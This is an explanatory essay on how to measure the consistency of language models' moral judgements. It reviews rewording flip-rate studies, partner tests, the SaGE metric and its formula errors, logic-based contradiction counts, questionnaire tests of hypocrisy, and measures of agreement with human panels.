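A flip rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people change their answers. Moore and colleagues put all the rewordings of their questions to 81 people, and several related questions on one topic to another 84. They scored inconsistency with a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the answers never vary and about 0.46 if they switch completely between two options. Models with at least 34 billion weights were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The models were less consistent on controversial topics. For example, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia but 0 on women's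 rights.

The comparison probably makes the models look more consistent relative to people than they are, because Moore and colleagues used the models' probabilities but had only single answers from people. A person who shifts from leaning slightly towards "yes" to leaning slightly towards "no" counts as having switched completely, while a model whose probability of "yes" moves from 55% to 45% counts as having hardly changed.

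The same problem may help explain why most of the starting models were more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. The Llama 3 starting model scored 0.12 on related questions. A model that gave every answer about the same probability would look very consistent on this measure without favouring any view. Moore and colleagues leave the cause open, partly because the companies had not released their fine-tuning data.

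Moore also doubts that developers should always want consistency. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), he says models should often represent a distribution of ideas rather than a single position. That is a reasonable aim for divisive questions, but changing the verdict at random is a poor way to achieve it. A user who asks about Lena once sees only one verdict and can't know that slightly different wording would have produced the other. A model could instead give the same reply each time and explain that people disagree.

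### Eleven versions of 2,939 dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied the whole design on a much larger scale. They collected 2,939 Reddit posts from the first three months of 2025, partly because recent posts were less likely to be in the models' training text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each post, and the researchers did not test it as a judge in case it favoured its own style. Four other models judged the posts at temperature 0.4, and could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information. The researchers ran each original post three times, took the most common verdict as the reference for that post, and compared 129,156 verdicts on edited posts with these references.

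The experiments used three kinds of edits. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Persuasion edits added a sentence meant to make the narrator look better or worse. Point-of-view edits either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person and removed all traces of the forum.

| Model | Original runs not unanimous | Surface flips | Persuasion flips | Point-of-view flips |
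|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary variation, which they put at 4–13%. But that range comes from the second column, which counts a post if any of its three runs differed. When only one run differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the rate at which two runs disagree is about two-thirds of the figure in the column, or 5.5% across the four models. GPT-4.1's surface flip rate is nearly twice even the uncorrected figure. Surface edits therefore probably change some verdicts, though not many.

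The point-of-view flips are far too common to be chance, but the edited story may not be the only cause. The prompts for these versions also replaced the forum's verdict labels with plainer ones and no longer mentioned Reddit. In one first-person edit, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?", while the narrator and events stayed the same. First-person edits flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and third-person edits flipped 27.3%. To isolate the effect of the narrator, testers would have to use the same instructions and labels for every version.

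Flips were more common on posts where the model was uncertain. The researchers ran 200 posts 15 times each, calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts from 14 of the runs, and used the remaining run as the reference verdict for counting flips. Keeping that run separate prevented one unusual answer from raising both measures. Entropy and flip rate correlated at between 0.23 and 0.49 in every model. A post with an entropy of 0.4 had roughly twice the predicted flip rate of a post with an entropy of 0.05. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were also much less stable than verdicts that blamed the other party. A company could find doubtful cases before writing any rewordings by repeating the original prompts and looking for split verdicts.

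### Changing the instructions instead of the story

Changing only the instructions also altered many verdicts. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions. On unedited posts, the first change flipped 22.8% of verdicts and the second 22.5%. They report 67.6% agreement between such structured prompts in their abstract, with a kappa of 0.55, but the averages in their appendix are somewhat higher, at 71% to 78% for the four models.

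These flip rates aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits. The researchers chose the 1,200 posts so that the four main verdicts were about equally common, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, so the smaller sample contains a larger share of unstable cases. Even so, the flip rate depends on both the model and the prompt, and the company should test the prompt it will actually use for its users' questions.

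The researchers also looked at whether the explanations changed. They counted confident words such as "clearly", subtracted hedges such as "perhaps", and divided by the length of the explanation. Third-person versions raised this score by 0.082 per 100 words, the largest change they found. They argue that presentation therefore affects how authoritatively a model gives advice. But the increase is only one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words, and each explanation was a single paragraph, so few users would notice it.

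Reasoning before the answer made little difference to stability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts on 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, and 58.6% for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't. The researchers also had a model search 9,831 reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a case before answering, for places where the reasoning model checked or reconsidered its view. Where such checking appeared under all three prompts, the verdicts agreed across prompts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where there was none. Different models tended to check themselves on the same posts, so the likeliest explanation is that difficult posts cause both the checking and the changes in verdict. The amount of checking is uncertain, because the main text reports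 it in 45.8% of traces and the appendix in 85.6%.

There is less evidence about newer models. Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with reasoning mode on or off. This is encouraging, but a model with a true flip rate of 26% would give matching verdicts on all ten pairs about one time in 20. The models also had fewer ways to flip, because they chose between two verdicts rather than the five in the Reddit study. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* found large swings in recent models, so they are not stable in every setting.

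### Whether a new narrator changes the moral facts

A change of narrator can justify a different verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly change how much control or intention the people in it seem to have. The narrator also affects how far a reader should trust the story. If Lena tells it herself, she may have left out that her flatmate had warned her about the late rent. We have less reason to suspect such an omission when a neutral observer describes the same events. An adviser could therefore reasonably be slower to blame the flatmate after hearing only from Lena.

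The persuasion edits suggest that models respond to what a narrator's words reveal about the narrator. In one post, a man wrote that he had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine had often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all posts, adding this kind of self-defence increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong increased it by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions are at least weak evidence of guilt, especially if those people know more than the post says. A narrator's confidence in their own innocence is much weaker evidence, although it might suggest that they haven't considered the other person's side.

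On the other hand, someone who writes "my friend" instead of "I" to avoid embarrassment hasn't changed what happened. The narrator should make no difference to whether an act was acceptable given the facts in the story, but may matter a great deal when deciding what to believe and do after hearing one side. The company's prompt is about whether the act was acceptable, while users of an advice service often want to know what to believe and do.

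Testers can partly check whether verdicts flip because of doubts about the narrator's honesty by adding the same sentence to both versions, such as "Everyone involved agrees that this is what happened." If the flips mostly disappear, the model was probably responding to those doubts. If they remain, the point of view or the style is affecting the verdict in some other way. Testers could also ask people to judge both versions. If people's verdicts shift in the same way, this would show only that the model resembles them, because both could be making the same mistake.

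It makes sense to base a stability score only on edits that nobody could reasonably think relevant to the verdict, such as reordering the answers or swapping in a synonym, and to report changes of narrator separately.

### The partner test

As the constant model showed, a model can also have a low flip rate because its verdicts don't depend on the story. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* makes the same point about a task in which eight models listed the morally relevant features of a situation. Irrelevant additions often changed how many features a model listed, but mostly left the substance of the list intact. The paper notes that a model giving the same generic list every time would have passed this test perfectly.

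Every stability test therefore needs a partner test, in which a morally relevant fact changes and the verdict should move. Suppose the company takes 50 dilemmas to which its model answered "unacceptable" and adds a fact to each that ought to excuse the person, as when Lena has twice tried to talk to her flatmate. It then compares the result with ordinary rewordings of the same 50 dilemmas. These figures are invented:

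| Model | Moves to "acceptable" after rewording | Moves to "acceptable" after the changed fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14% | 60% | 46 points |
| Model B | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Constant model | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Random model | About 50% | About 50% | About 0 points |

Model B changes its verdict less often than model A when a case is reworded, but the second test shows that it also hardly responds when the facts change. The difference between the two rates is about zero for both the constant model and the random one, so a model can't score well by never changing its verdict or by changing it at random. The company should still publish both rates, because a model that changes its verdict on 40% of rewordings and 86% of changed facts would also score 46 points.

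*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* is a large partner test. It starts from 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios and changes one of three things. It spells out the benefit of breaking a moral rule, describes the victims' suffering vividly, or replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. For each scenario it calculates

$$CPS = p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{changed version}) - p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original})$$

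Averaging both probabilities over the six question forms separates the effect of the changed story from the effect of how the question is asked. Nearly all of the 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept firmly to the rules in the original scenarios moved about as much as the others, so a model's original verdicts are of little use in predicting how it will respond to new facts.

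The study also compared the models with 132 people on 20 scenarios. People's judgements shifted most when the victim was someone close to them, while most models' judgements shifted most when a benefit was made explicit. How often a model agreed with people on the original scenarios did not predict how closely its shifts matched theirs. GPT-4o mini matched the human judgement on 65% of the originals. An older model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched on 35%, but its shifts were closer to the human ones than GPT-4o mini's for two of the three kinds of change. These comparisons are rough, because with 20 scenarios a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and most of the reported correlations were below that.

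Testers also have to decide which changes ought to matter. The study counts vivid suffering as a morally relevant change because psychologists have found that it influences people. But if hostages are already in danger in the original scenario, mentioning their "terrified screams" may add no new information. One could then argue that a good judge should give the same verdict, so the edit could belong in the stability test. Family ties are just as contentious, since some people think we owe more to our relatives and others think morality requires impartiality.

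For the same reason, it is hard to say whether recent changes in the models are improvements. The study found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to the three kinds of change than older ones did, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek responded more. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models may be better at ignoring emotional pressure, or they may be applying rules too rigidly. The company could find out which is true of its own model by changing facts that almost everyone agrees are relevant, such as whether Lena had already tried to speak to her flatmate.

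## Comparing the reasons given across rewordings

Suppose the company's model answers "unacceptable" to both wordings of Lena's case. After the original, it explains that flatmates should try to settle a problem between themselves before they involve the landlord. After the rewording, it explains that Lena should have told the landlord as soon as the first payment was late. The two answers count as a match in the flip rate, but the first explanation implies that Lena went to the landlord too soon, and the second that she went too late. A user with a similar flatmate problem would get opposite advice from them.

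Reasons can also differ without conflicting. "She should have spoken to him first" and "she put his home at risk" can both be true, and a careful adviser might mention either. Testers therefore have to decide whether to look for differences or contradictions.

The flip rate can't compare reasons because it needs a fixed list of answers. Two paragraphs of free text are almost never identical, so an exact comparison would count nearly every rewording as a flip. Counting shared words is not much better. "She should have talked to him" and "A conversation ought to have come first" make the same point but share only the words "have" and "to".

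### From rewordings to a score

One solution is to compare the meanings of the reasons. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) defines moral consistency as following equivalent rules of thumb when the same situation is worded differently. A rule of thumb is a short general judgement, such as "you should talk to people before you report them". Calculating the paper's metric, Semantic Graph Entropy, takes five steps.

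1. A language model called Vicuna-13b writes five rewordings of a moral question. Software keeps only those that score above 0.8 on ParaScore, a metric that rewards new wording with the same meaning.
2. The model under test answers each rewording.
3. Vicuna reads each question with its answer and writes down the rule of thumb that the answer seems to follow.
4. Another network converts each rule into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists.
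5. A formula treats the rules as points in a network, with links that depend on how similar they are, and produces a single score.

Bonagiri and colleagues used this method to build the Moral Consistency Corpus. They drew 10,000 questions at random from an existing collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and expanded them into 50,000. The corpus also contains the answers of 11 models and the extracted rules. The researchers checked samples of Vicuna's rewordings before choosing that model, but they warn that nobody checked all the rewordings and rules.

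The third step is the hardest to trust. Its prompt includes a worked example in which someone asks when it is worth fighting a losing battle and gets the answer "It is never worth it." The example gives the rule behind this answer as "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." But the answer doesn't mention cowardice, and a person could give it out of prudence or concern for their comrades. Vicuna may likewise supply principles that the tested model never expressed. Even a rule that fits the answer perfectly may not be what produced it, and testing that would require a different kind of experiment.

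### What the formula measures

The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\| \, \|v_j\|}$$

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the sentences are unrelated. The method adds up each rule's similarity to all n rules, including itself, and converts these totals into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{j} \text{sim}(v_i, v_j)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{sim}(v_i, v_j)}$$

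The paper then prints the rest of the calculation as

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \text{sim}(v_i, v_j)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad I = \lambda \sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{SaGE} = 1 - \frac{I}{\log n}$$

The entropy of these shares shows only how evenly the similarity is spread over the rules. It reaches its maximum when three rules are identical, because each has a third of the total, and also when they are unrelated, because each is then similar only to itself and again has a third. Only λ, which represents the mean similarity, distinguishes the two cases. High entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of inconsistency, although Bonagiri and colleagues describe it as one.

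The printed formulas also can't have produced the published scores. The logarithm of a share is never positive, so with positive similarities I is negative and SaGE is above 1, but all the published scores are below 1. Entropy normally has a minus sign in front, but adding one here gives identical rules the lowest score. A smaller error is that the sum in λ includes each rule's similarity to itself, while the divisor counts only pairs of different rules.

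The simplest fix is to restore the minus sign and replace λ with the mean distance between different rules, where distance is one minus similarity. The paper defines the links in its network as distances, so the researchers may have meant this. The table shows the results for three rules.

| | All identical | All unrelated | Two identical, one unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, p | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
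| Entropy divided by log n | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Mean similarity of different rules | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| SaGE as printed | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| With a minus sign and no self-comparisons in λ | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| With a minus sign and mean distance | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

The repaired score is almost the same as the mean similarity, even when one rule differs from the others, so a company could report the mean similarity and lose very little. If it prefers SaGE, it should first run the released code on a few identical answers and a few unrelated ones to see which calculation the code performs.

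### How well the score matches human readers

To validate the metric, Bonagiri and colleagues selected 500 questions that called for a moral opinion. Annotators marked each pair of answers as having the same meaning, different meanings, or uncertain. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.868 (like kappa, alpha allows for agreement by chance). The researchers then calculated how strongly several metrics correlated with the human ratings, first using the answers and then the extracted rules.

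| Metric | What it compares | Answers | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared words and phrases | 0.391 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE | Shared words and phrases | 0.459 | 0.476 |
| BERTScore | Meanings of individual words in context | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| SaGE | Meanings of whole sentences | 0.561 | 0.592 |

A correlation of 0.592 means SaGE accounts for about 35% of the variation in the ratings. Its correlation is modestly higher than BERTScore's, but the difference may have little to do with graph entropy, because SaGE also uses a different embedding model. A fairer comparison would be with the plain average of SaGE's own cosine similarities.

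The annotators judged whether answers were equivalent, not whether they were morally consistent. They would presumably have marked "she should have spoken to him first" and "she put his home at risk" as different, although one person could believe both. The validation therefore supports SaGE as a rough measure of whether answers mean the same thing, but it doesn't show that a low score indicates a conflict of principle.

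Rules that contradict each other might also get a high score. "You should report a late payment at once" and "you should not report a late payment at once" differ by one word, and embeddings can place such sentences close together. SaGE's embedding model should separate them better than most, since its training included sentence pairs labelled as contradictions. The company could check by writing 50 pairs of opposite rules and seeing whether they score lower than pairs that agree.

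All 11 models date from 2023 or earlier, so their individual scores are out of date. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score for answers (0.681), followed by GPT-4 (0.641), both on a tenth of the corpus. For the extracted rules, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led with 0.575, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.478 and GPT-4 scored 0.438. Extracting the rules was meant to reveal the principles behind the answers, but it also changed which model looked most consistent. Madur's rewording test covered newer models but compared only their verdicts.

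Bonagiri and colleagues conclude from the top score of 0.681 that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. This conclusion is hard to justify without knowing what a consistent person would score, because a similarity of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of the answers agree.

Their temperature experiment is a partial reference point. When they asked the same question five times, consistency fell as the temperature rose. When they used five rewordings instead, temperature made almost no difference. They infer that consistency is an intrinsic property of a model, but the rewordings may have varied the answers so much that random sampling added little. Either way, the score for repeated questions is the right baseline, just as repeat disagreement is for the flip rate. The extraction step also needs its own baseline, because they accept that Vicuna can extract different rules from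 the same answer, and that difference is noise from Vicuna.

Some evidence suggests that the metric responds to what it should. When Bonagiri and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep a human-written rule in mind, its score on the 500 questions rose from 0.438 to 0.548, though some of the increase may have come from answers borrowing the rule's wording.

### Translating answers into logic

A test for contradictions would avoid penalising reasons that merely differ. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, attempted one by translating models' answers into formal logic. They wrote four scenarios, including one in which a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her late husband and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical schools, without naming the school. Deontology judges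 acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their effect on overall well-being, and virtue ethics by the character they express.

Three fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered all 36 prompts. Software agents built on Google's Gemini then worked with human annotators to translate the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary or possible and, in an extension, for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For each model, scenario and school, the researchers compared the three answers in pairs and reported the share of pairs that conflicted.

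One of the conflicts shows what the method can do. In one answer about the dementia case, GPT-OSS wrote that a strict Kantian ethic would condemn any lie. In another, it wrote that Kantian ethics recognises diminished autonomy, so that the duty to preserve a patient's dignity can override strict truth-telling. In slightly simplified symbols, the two claims are

$$K \rightarrow F(\text{lie}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (K \wedge D \wedge O(R)) \rightarrow P(\text{lie})$$

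Here K means that Kantian ethics applies, D that the mother's autonomy is diminished, and O(R) that there is a duty to preserve her dignity. F means forbidden and P means permitted. If K, D and O(R) all hold, the lie is both forbidden and permitted. Both answers defended the lie, so comparing the verdicts would not have revealed this conflict, which is admittedly about what Kant's theory implies rather than about the model's practical advice.

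The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is seven conflicts among nine pairs, all from the deontological prompts about the dementia case. Adding up all the results tables gives 19 conflicts among 108 pairs, or about 18%. Nine of the 19 came from the deontological prompts, seven from the utilitarian prompts and three from the virtue prompts. Even the 18% is uncertain because of both the prompts and the translation.

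Nokhiz and colleagues describe the three prompts in each set as differing only in phrasing and framing, but the questions are often about different acts. In the dementia case, one prompt contains the claim that lying to the mother violates a universal duty, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" In the other two, the same question is about telling her the truth. A person with settled views would discuss different considerations when answering about each act. Each prompt also includes an argument for one side before the question, so the experiment partly measures how far a model follows a leading question.

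The translation can also create conflicts. All three pairs of Llama's answers to those prompts count as contradictory. One answer concluded that the morality of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. Another said it depends on long-term consequences and on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. The third named the child's motivations and the mother's needs. These answers are compatible in ordinary English, since the morality of a choice can depend on all of those things. But the translators turned "depends on" into "if and only if", which made each list a complete definition of moral correctness.

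Even then, the statements don't strictly contradict each other, because they could all be true. If M is true exactly when A is, and also exactly when B is, it follows only that A is true exactly when B is, which may be an odd claim. Without these three pairs, the 78% would fall to four in nine, or 44%.

The method can also miss a reversal in the model's judgement. Another scenario asks whether a library system should expand its busiest branches or spread its money evenly over the smaller ones. In one answer to the deontological prompts, Llama called favouring the busy branches more defensible than insisting on an even split. In the next, it recommended the even split and wrote that expanding only the busy branches could be seen as systemic discrimination. Most readers would notice the reversal, but the study reports no conflicts for this set. This is probably because the translation used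 different symbols for "morally defensible" and "morally justifiable", so the formulas did not contradict each other.

Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation may lose nuance when an answer hedges. These examples suggest a larger problem, because there are errors in both directions and the true contradiction rate could be higher or lower than reported. The logic is exact, but it only checks the translated statements. Before relying on such a count, the company would need people to read the original answers behind every reported conflict and behind a sample of the pairs that passed.

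### Stated values and particular cases

Principles can also conflict with verdicts on other cases. Someone who says fairness matters most but sees nothing wrong with cheating in an exam could be called a hypocrite. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two instruments from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers values in general. For example, respondents rate how relevant it is to a moral judgement whether someone acted unfairly. The Moral Foundations Vignettes describe particular acts, such as an athlete taking a shortcut in a marathon, and respondents rate how wrong each one is.

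The researchers gave both instruments to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in a single conversation, 100 times in each order. They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but dropped them because these models wrote too much or seldom followed the answer format. GPT-4 had 189 valid runs and Claude 2.1 had 158, which the researchers compared with data from earlier studies of people.

Nunes and colleagues measured consistency within the questionnaire and within the vignettes using Cronbach's alpha, which is high if scores on items about the same value rise and fall together. GPT-4 averaged 0.81 on the questionnaire and 0.72 on the vignettes, Claude 2.1 averaged 0.46 and 0.91, and people averaged 0.74 and 0.87. They then tested how well the questionnaire scores predicted the vignette ratings. In people, the scores explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in the ratings, and each value's score predicted judgements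 about violations of that value. In the models, the scores explained at most about 10%, and the value that predicted a judgement was seldom the one violated. Claude's purity score, for instance, predicted its ratings for every kind of violation. Nunes and colleagues concluded that both models behaved as hypocrites.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figures come from differences between people, while the models' figures come from differences between repeated runs of one model, which are mostly random. People who care more about loyalty also condemn disloyalty more harshly. A model that rated fairness as extremely relevant and condemned every act of cheating on every run would be perfectly coherent, but its scores would never vary, so they couldn't predict anything. Claude 2.1 came close to this. Its answer to each of the 30 questionnaire items was the same on every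 valid run in which the questionnaire came first. Nunes and colleagues list such fixed answers as a caveat and use them to explain Claude's low alpha on the questionnaire.

A better test would use their own definition of hypocrisy and count how often a model calls a value highly relevant and then rates a clear violation of it as "not at all wrong". Alternatively, testers could give both instruments to many different models and see whether those that put more weight on loyalty also judge disloyalty more harshly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are long superseded, so the results are of historical interest, but the question still seems worth asking. Nair and Wang later found that the values implied by small models' short answers were only weakly related to those implied by their long arguments.

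### Choosing what to count

| Measure | What counts as inconsistency | Errors that the method can add |
|---|---|---|
| SaGE | Rules of thumb with dissimilar meanings, even if they are compatible | Rewordings that change the question, rules that the answer doesn't contain, opposite rules with similar embeddings |
| Modal logic | Statements that cannot all be true | Hedges translated as definitions, one idea translated into two symbols |
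| Questionnaire and vignettes | General values that fail to predict judgements of particular acts | Random variation between runs treated like differences between people |

These definitions can give very different results. In the earlier invented example, the company's model kept its verdict on 86 of 100 reworded dilemmas. Suppose two people read the reasons for those 86 pairs and judge that 60 pairs give the same reason, 20 give different but compatible reasons, and six give contradictory reasons. A perfect measure of similarity would give lower scores to 26 pairs, while a perfect test for contradictions would flag only six. The company probably cares most about those six, because users who relied on the explanations could draw opposite lessons from the same verdict.

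With only 100 dilemmas, human readers can do this sorting. For thousands of dilemmas, the company would need a model to help, and could use the hand-sorted pairs to measure that model's mistakes before relying on its counts. Of the three methods, only the questionnaire avoids this problem, because it collects numbers and needs no second model to interpret them. But it can't detect the conflict between the two explanations about Lena, because it doesn't collect explanations.

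Vague reasons can make these text comparisons uninformative, just as a constant verdict makes the flip rate uninformative. A model that defended every verdict with "good communication matters in any shared home" would get a nearly perfect similarity score and never contradict itself. But it would fail the partner test if it still criticised Lena for not communicating after she had twice tried to talk to her flatmate.

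## Comparison with human answers: agreement with target values

Once the company has adopted the panel's answers as its target values, it can measure how closely its model matches them. The simplest measure is majority agreement, often called accuracy, which is the share of dilemmas on which the model gives the panel's majority verdict. As the constant model showed, this share depends on the mix of verdicts, so the company should also report kappa. Neither figure reflects how divided the panel was. A model that misses the majority on Lena's case, where 36 of 50 people answered "unacceptable", is penalised as much as one that misses it on a case where 49 people agreed.

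The company can learn more by collecting ratings instead of verdicts, or by comparing the full spread of answers, and each approach needs its own measures.

### Measures for ratings

Suppose the panel members rate how wrong each act is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and the company averages their ratings. Pearson's correlation, r, measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall in step with these averages:

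$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

Here h_i is the panel's average rating of act i, m_i is the model's rating, and the bars mark averages over all the acts. If the points lie on a rising straight line, r is 1. The mean absolute error is simply the average size of the gap between the two ratings:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

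Three invented models, each rating the same five acts, show how far the two measures can differ.

| | Ratings of five acts | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | | |
| Exaggerating model | 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5, 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Harsh model | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Coarse model | 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5.5, 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.4 |

The exaggerating model's ratings correlate perfectly with the panel's, although they match on only one act. They differ from the panel's by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.6. The coarse model has the lowest correlation because it gives the same rating to acts that the panel rates differently. However, its ratings are the closest to the panel's on average.

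A constant shift or a stretched scale does not affect correlation. That is harmless if the company only wants to rank cases, for instance to send the most serious ones to a human adviser first. But if a rating of 5 triggers a warning, the harsh model would issue one for an act that the panel rated 4.

Testers can detect both problems by fitting a straight line to the ratings and reporting its slope and intercept. The exaggerating model has a slope of 1.5, and the harsh model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1. *StereoTales* (2026) reports these figures alongside the correlations for 23 models that rated how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were. Gemini and Gemma models gave nearly every attribute lower harm ratings than people did, by as much as a point. Much of the difference between model families was an overall shift like this, and the difference shrank when the researchers subtracted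 each model's average rating.

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so it helps to break them down by type of case. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked moral vignettes roughly as people do. But the models rated disloyalty less severely than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely.

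### Measures for the spread of answers

For verdicts, the company can compare the share of the panel that gave each answer with the share of the model's runs that did. This is distributional agreement, and its simplest measure is the total variation distance:

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here p_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and q_k is the share of the model's runs that gave it. The distance is 0 if the shares match and 1 if people and the model never give the same answer. Suppose a panel splits 60 to 40 on every dilemma and the model always gives the majority's answer. The model's majority agreement is 100%, but its total variation distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. With only two answers, the distance is the absolute difference between the human and model shares for either answer.

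A model that misses the majority answer can even match the spread of human answers better than one that gives it. On Lena's case, 72% of the panel answered "unacceptable". A model that always gives that answer is at a distance of 0.28 from the panel, while one that gives it on 48% of runs is at a distance of only 0.24, although it gives the minority answer more often than not. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports a similar pattern. Claude 3 Haiku agreed with people on only 45% of the original scenarios, fewer than GPT-4o mini, but it matched people's uncertainty much more closely. The newer Claude 4.5 and GPT models were overconfident, even where their preferences differed from those of most people.

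The Jensen–Shannon divergence also compares two distributions, by measuring how far each lies from their average, M:

$$JS(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}KL(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2}KL(Q \,\|\, M)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the rewording experiments. KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever the model never gives an answer that some people gave, and averaging the distributions first avoids this. For the panel that splits 60 to 40 and the model that always sides with the majority, M is 80 to 20 and the divergence is 0.24 with logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms it is 0.16, and some researchers report the square root, which is 0.49 or 0.40. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the stages of moral reasoning in models' explanations with those typical of people, and reports an average of 0.71. That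 can't be the divergence in natural logarithms without the square root, because it never exceeds 0.69.

Total variation is easier to interpret, and for two answers the company gains little by using anything else.

### What a correlation of 0.95 was worth

In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's on 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, and the ratings ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. This result started a long argument about whether models could stand in for people in psychology experiments.

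Each prompt helped the model by including four examples with their human ratings, drawn from a separate set of 16, according to the online review *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*. The researchers also checked whether GPT-3.5 could complete the scenarios from their opening words, which would have suggested that it had memorised them. This check can find memorised wording, but the training text could still have contained many opinions about similar acts.

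Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. A correlation of 0.95 means that a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in the average ratings, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the responses matched 95% of the time. The correlation doesn't measure how far the model's ratings were from the human averages or, because it uses averages, how much people disagreed with each other.

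Dillion and colleagues interpreted their headline result cautiously, calling it "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on obvious features such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. They also found exceptions, for example that people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 didn't. They warned that a model can act as only a single participant because it tends to reduce many people's views to the most common one.

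Other researchers soon gave reasons to heed that warning. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects are indispensable in various ways. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with the same version of GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because the model gave virtually the same answer on every run, even to questions about politics and moral philosophy, which they called the "correct answer" effect. The model's answers therefore showed almost none of the variation found among people, even though they had correlated well with people's average answers.

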